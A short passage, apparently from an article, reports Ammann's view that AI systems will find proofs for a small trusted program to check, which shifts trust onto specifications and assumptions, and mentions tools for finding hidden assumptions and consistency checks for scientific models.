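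Ammann expects AI systems to do most of the work of finding proofs, which a small, trusted program can then check. As this gets easier, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people will have to examine those carefully. For example, a program can confirm that 1,000 litres a minute is enough for 100 households using at most 10 litres each, no matter which AI system wrote the proof, but not that there are only 100 households or that nobody has installed a wider pipe. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and cases in which a specification allows something they didn't intend.

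Ammann suggests that verification may have to check scientific models of the climate, epidemics or the economy for consistency instead of correctness. That could expose contradictions between the parts of a model, but parts that share a false assumption can still be consistent with one another.
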